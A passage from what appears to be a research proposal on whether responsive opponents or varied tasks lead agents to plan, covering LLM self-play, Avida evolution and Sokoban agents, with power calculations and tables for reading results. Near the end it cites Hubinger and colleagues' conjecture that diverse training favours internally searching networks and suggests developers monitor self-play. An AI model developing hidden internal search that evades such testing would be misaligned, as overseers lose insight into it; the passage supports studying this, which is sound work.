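| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% |

The larger set of games worked best for three models, but the problems without games worked best for Mistral-Nemo, by 5.8 points. A study of a single model could have supported either conclusion. The smaller models only imitated records of play in this part of the experiment and never faced an opponent, so it compares two kinds of reasoning text and doesn't show what an opponent's responses add.

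The number of game families also mattered. With the same number of recorded games, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23. A puzzle group with only a few kinds of puzzle could do worse for that reason alone. One solution is to turn each game into a puzzle. In a grid game, the player could try to complete the same pattern while the other squares fill at random. In a trading game, a fixed price list could replace the other trader.

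Automatically generated games and puzzles need to be checked. Li and colleagues deliberately put errors in their three starting games. When they reversed the rule for who wins, the games passed every automatic check except one, which compared each game with a second program that another model had written from the same rules.

#### Making the groups comparable

"Equal tokens" should mean equal numbers of tokens that the model learns from. The model learns from both players' text in self-play, but only from its own text against fixed opponents. If each player writes 2,000 tokens a game, 100 million tokens require 25,000 games of self-play or 50,000 games against fixed opponents. The fixed opponents should be frozen copies of the same model from other runs.

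All groups also need the same learning rule. Li and colleagues continued training Qwen3-4B-Base with self-play after it had imitated the larger model. Its average rose from 62.5% to 64.9% with their own rule, but only to 62.7% with the rule from Liu and colleagues. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the 1.7-point difference between games and other problems for the same model.

The reward may limit what any of the groups learn. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that self-play rewarded only for winning teaches tricks that work in one game, because the reward does not favour reasoning that is useful elsewhere. If self-play adds nothing in this experiment, the result will apply only to training with that kind of reward.

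#### Choosing the shared test

The test should not resemble one group's training more than another's. Contests between the trained models are a poor choice because they can make a capable model look hopeless. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on poker and on trading, then tested them on a dice game that neither had played. In contests among the specialists, the poker model won 91.7% of its dice games and the trading model won 1.1%, yet both won more than 98% against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

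Problems whose answers a program can check would be better. In a scheduling problem, for example, the most attractive first step might make the rest of the schedule impossible. The experimenter can also change one step in a model's written plan and see whether the model's later choices change accordingly. If they don't, the plan may have little to do with how the model chooses.

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in about 25 hours on eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. At that rate, 17 runs in each of the three groups would take about 10,200 GPU-hours.

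### How many runs each experiment needs

Chance differences between runs can hide a real effect. The power of an experiment is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and experimenters often aim for 80%. They commonly use a 5% significance level, accepting a 5% risk of seeing an effect when none exists.

The hardest logic function evolved in 17 of Zaman and colleagues' 50 populations with co-adapting parasites, or 34%. Suppose that 34% of the populations in one Avida condition pass the look-ahead test and 10% pass in another. For two groups of equal size with success rates p₁ and p₂, and an average rate p̄, the number of runs needed in each group is about

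n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.34 and 0.10, p̄ is 0.22 and n is about 46. Fisher's exact test, which Zaman and colleagues used, is stricter and needs about 54. Fifty runs in each cell are only just enough to compare two cells.

#### Why interactions need more runs

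Suppose that individual runs have variance σ² and that each of four cells has n runs, so each cell mean has variance σ²/n. A main effect is half the sum of two differences between cell means. Halving a sum divides its variance by four:

Variance of a main effect = ¼ × 4σ²/n = σ²/n

An interaction uses the same four means without halving them:

Variance of an interaction = 4σ²/n

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. A main effect of 24 percentage points needs 46 runs in each arm, or 23 in each of the four cells. An interaction of 24 points needs about 92 in each cell.

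The Avida experiment would need 1,104 runs to have 92 in each of its 12 cells. The extra runs matter most in the four corner cells, where predators are absent or co-adapting and q is 0 or 1. The experimenter could reduce the total to 768 by doing 92 runs in each of those four cells and 50 in each of the other eight.

#### What 20 agents per cell can detect

The puzzle experiment has only 20 agents in each cell. If it recorded only whether each agent plans, it would have less than an even chance of telling 34% from 10%. The planning score contains more information. Suppose the scores of agents in the same cell have a standard deviation of 8 points. The experiment then has 80% power to detect these differences:

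| Comparison | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Two opponent conditions, averaged over the three numbers of levels | 4 points |
| Two single cells | 7 points |
| An interaction among four cells | 10 points |

For the language model, 17 runs in each group are enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, which is 2 points if repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. In Li and colleagues' comparison, games led other problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points on the three models where games did best.

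The experimenter should name the main comparison in each experiment before the first run. Twelve cells make 66 possible pairs, and about three of them would look significant even if nothing had any effect.

### How to read the results

These are the main outcomes that the puzzle experiment could produce, with the most likely reading of each:

| Planning scores | Reading |
|---|---|
| Rise with the number of levels, equally in all opponent conditions | Varied levels favour planning, and opponents add nothing over this range |
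| Are higher with co-adapting opponents at every number of levels | An opponent's response favours planning by itself |
| Are equally high with co-adapting and replayed opponents, and lower with obstacles | Opponents help, but they don't need to respond to the agent |
| Are higher with co-adapting opponents only when there are many levels | The two pressures work in combination |
| Are higher with co-adapting opponents only when there are 10 levels | A responsive opponent can make up for a lack of varied levels |
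| Are lower with co-adapting opponents | Opponents reward quick reactions over planning, or training never settled |
| Are high and about equal in all nine cells | The puzzle itself leads agents to plan, whatever the opponents and levels |
| Are near zero in all nine cells | The pressures don't produce planning here, provided that the trial was fair |

To support the last reading, the experimenter should train the same network alone on the 900,000 levels that Bush and colleagues used and confirm that her method finds plans in it. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the training or the test, and the zeros are not evidence about social or ecological pressure.

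An observed difference of zero between two opponent conditions also needs a confidence interval. With 60 agents in each condition and the same standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +3 points. That would rule out an average effect larger than 3 points for these opponents and levels, but not a smaller one. Even that conclusion would be too strong if opponents barely affected the agents' scores during training.

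The Avida results can be read in much the same way, with q in place of the number of levels. A disagreement between the two experiments would be especially informative. Suppose co-adapting opponents led to planning in the trained networks but not in the evolved programs. Looking ahead might have been useful to the prey but too hard for random mutations to produce. The experimenter could test this by adding a few copies of her handwritten program to populations in each condition. If the copies spread only where predators co-adapt, selection favours looking ahead there, even though it didn't evolve.

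### What the results would show about animals

Networks train by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the reward and then adjusts all the connections together. Evolution relies on random mutations and selection among whole organisms. A network also gets feedback on thousands of moves, whereas an organism's life produces a single result, the number of its offspring. Gradient descent might therefore find a way to plan that evolution would take far longer to reach. Evolution has the advantage that populations keep many variants at once, including some that are slightly harmful but lead to something better.

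Animals also inherit genes that build a brain, which then learns, whereas in the puzzle experiment a single process sets every connection in the network. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which experiences lead a learner to plan than about which conditions select for a brain that can plan. The Avida experiment tests selection directly, but its organisms are much simpler. If both experiments gave the same answer, it would be unlikely to result from how the agents improve.

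#### The price of a larger brain

An experiment that puts no penalty on network capacity can hide a pressure as well as exaggerate one. Suppose planning raises an animal's reproductive success by 2% without opponents and by 6% with responsive ones, but the brain tissue needed for planning lowers it by 4%.

| | Gain from planning | Net gain if the brain is free | Net gain if the brain costs 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
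| No opponents | 2% | 2% | −2% |
| Responsive opponents | 6% | 6% | 2% |

If agents incur no penalty for having brains, planning spreads with or without opponents, so counting the planners shows no difference between the conditions. With a 4% penalty, planning spreads only where there are opponents. With an 8% penalty, it would spread in neither condition.

The puzzle experiment should therefore compare several penalties for computation. Agents could choose how many times to update their memory before each move, with a small penalty for each update. Avida already penalizes computation, since every instruction takes processing time to execute and a longer program takes longer to copy.

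If co-adapting opponents led to planning in both experiments over a wide range of penalties for thinking, biologists would know that this pressure can be enough to produce planning, even when the penalty is large. They could then test the prediction that animals plan more in species whose rivals, predators or prey adapt to them than in related species without such opponents. They still wouldn't know whether this pressure led to planning in the ancestors of apes or crows.

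### What the results would show about large networks

If planning scores rose with the number of levels, regardless of the opponents, this would support Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that diverse tasks favour networks that search. Developers would then have a reason to test agents for internal planning each time they add training environments. If responsive opponents raised the scores more than extra levels did, developers would have more reason to monitor self-play.

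Large language models have learned from text written by people who plan, so training on games might only make a model use an ability it already had. The language-model experiment can show whether training against opponents improves such a model's reasoning, but it can't show where the ability first came from.

Researchers could connect this experiment's results with those of the puzzle experiment by searching for plans inside a language model before and after each kind of training. The search would be harder than in Sokoban, where the experimenter knows which facts a plan should contain.

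### Whether toy experiments can show anything about the real world

A sceptic could argue that these experiments would show only how their own toy worlds work. The experimenter chooses the size of the board, the skill of the opponents and the movement of the food, and every choice changes how much an agent gains from planning. With enough freedom over these settings, she could make either pressure look stronger. Nobody knows which settings correspond to an ancient forest or to the training of a large model, so she has no principled way to choose them.

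The agents also lack what may matter most: a body, a childhood, a culture and, for the puzzle agents, any exposure to text. The puzzle agents' planning may also be a special case, because the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, while brains and language models don't start with a map of each problem. Results can differ even between fairly similar systems. For example, the ranking of games and other problems changed for one of four language models.

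The size of an effect in a toy world is no guide to its size elsewhere, and a result from a single setting deserves little trust. But some conclusions don't depend on size. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that networks can learn to plan only by dealing with other agents, and the Sokoban agents, which learned to plan while training alone, are one.

Toy worlds can also show that a simple cause is sufficient. Field researchers had found that the number of species tends to peak in moderately productive environments, but they disagreed about why. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* describes an Avida experiment that varied only the supply of resources and produced the same peak in diversity. This shows that the pattern can arise without the other proposed causes, though it doesn't prove that resource supply explains the pattern in any particular forest.

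Using very different kinds of agent also helps. The review points out that all living species share ancestors, so even a pattern that appears in bacteria, plants and flies could be a quirk of life on Earth. Self-copying programs don't share that ancestry, so if they show the same pattern, it is more likely to hold for evolving systems in general. If they don't, the difference suggests that the digital world lacks some important factor.

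The best answer to the worry that the settings are arbitrary is to test many settings and report where the result changes. A biologist who knows how fast a species' food supply shifts, or a developer who knows how many environments a model trained on, can then see which part of the range applies to their case, provided the range is wide enough to include it.

How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that responsive opponents drove the evolution of planning in primates. If she judges a positive result in the puzzle experiment to be 1.5 times as likely if they did than if they didn't, that result should raise her estimate to 60%. She might reasonably judge the same result to be four times as likely if responsive opponents lead larger networks of the same type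 to plan, which would raise an estimate of 50% for that claim to 80%. Both ratios are judgements, but the second should be much higher because the larger networks learn in the same way as the puzzle agents and differ from them mainly in size.
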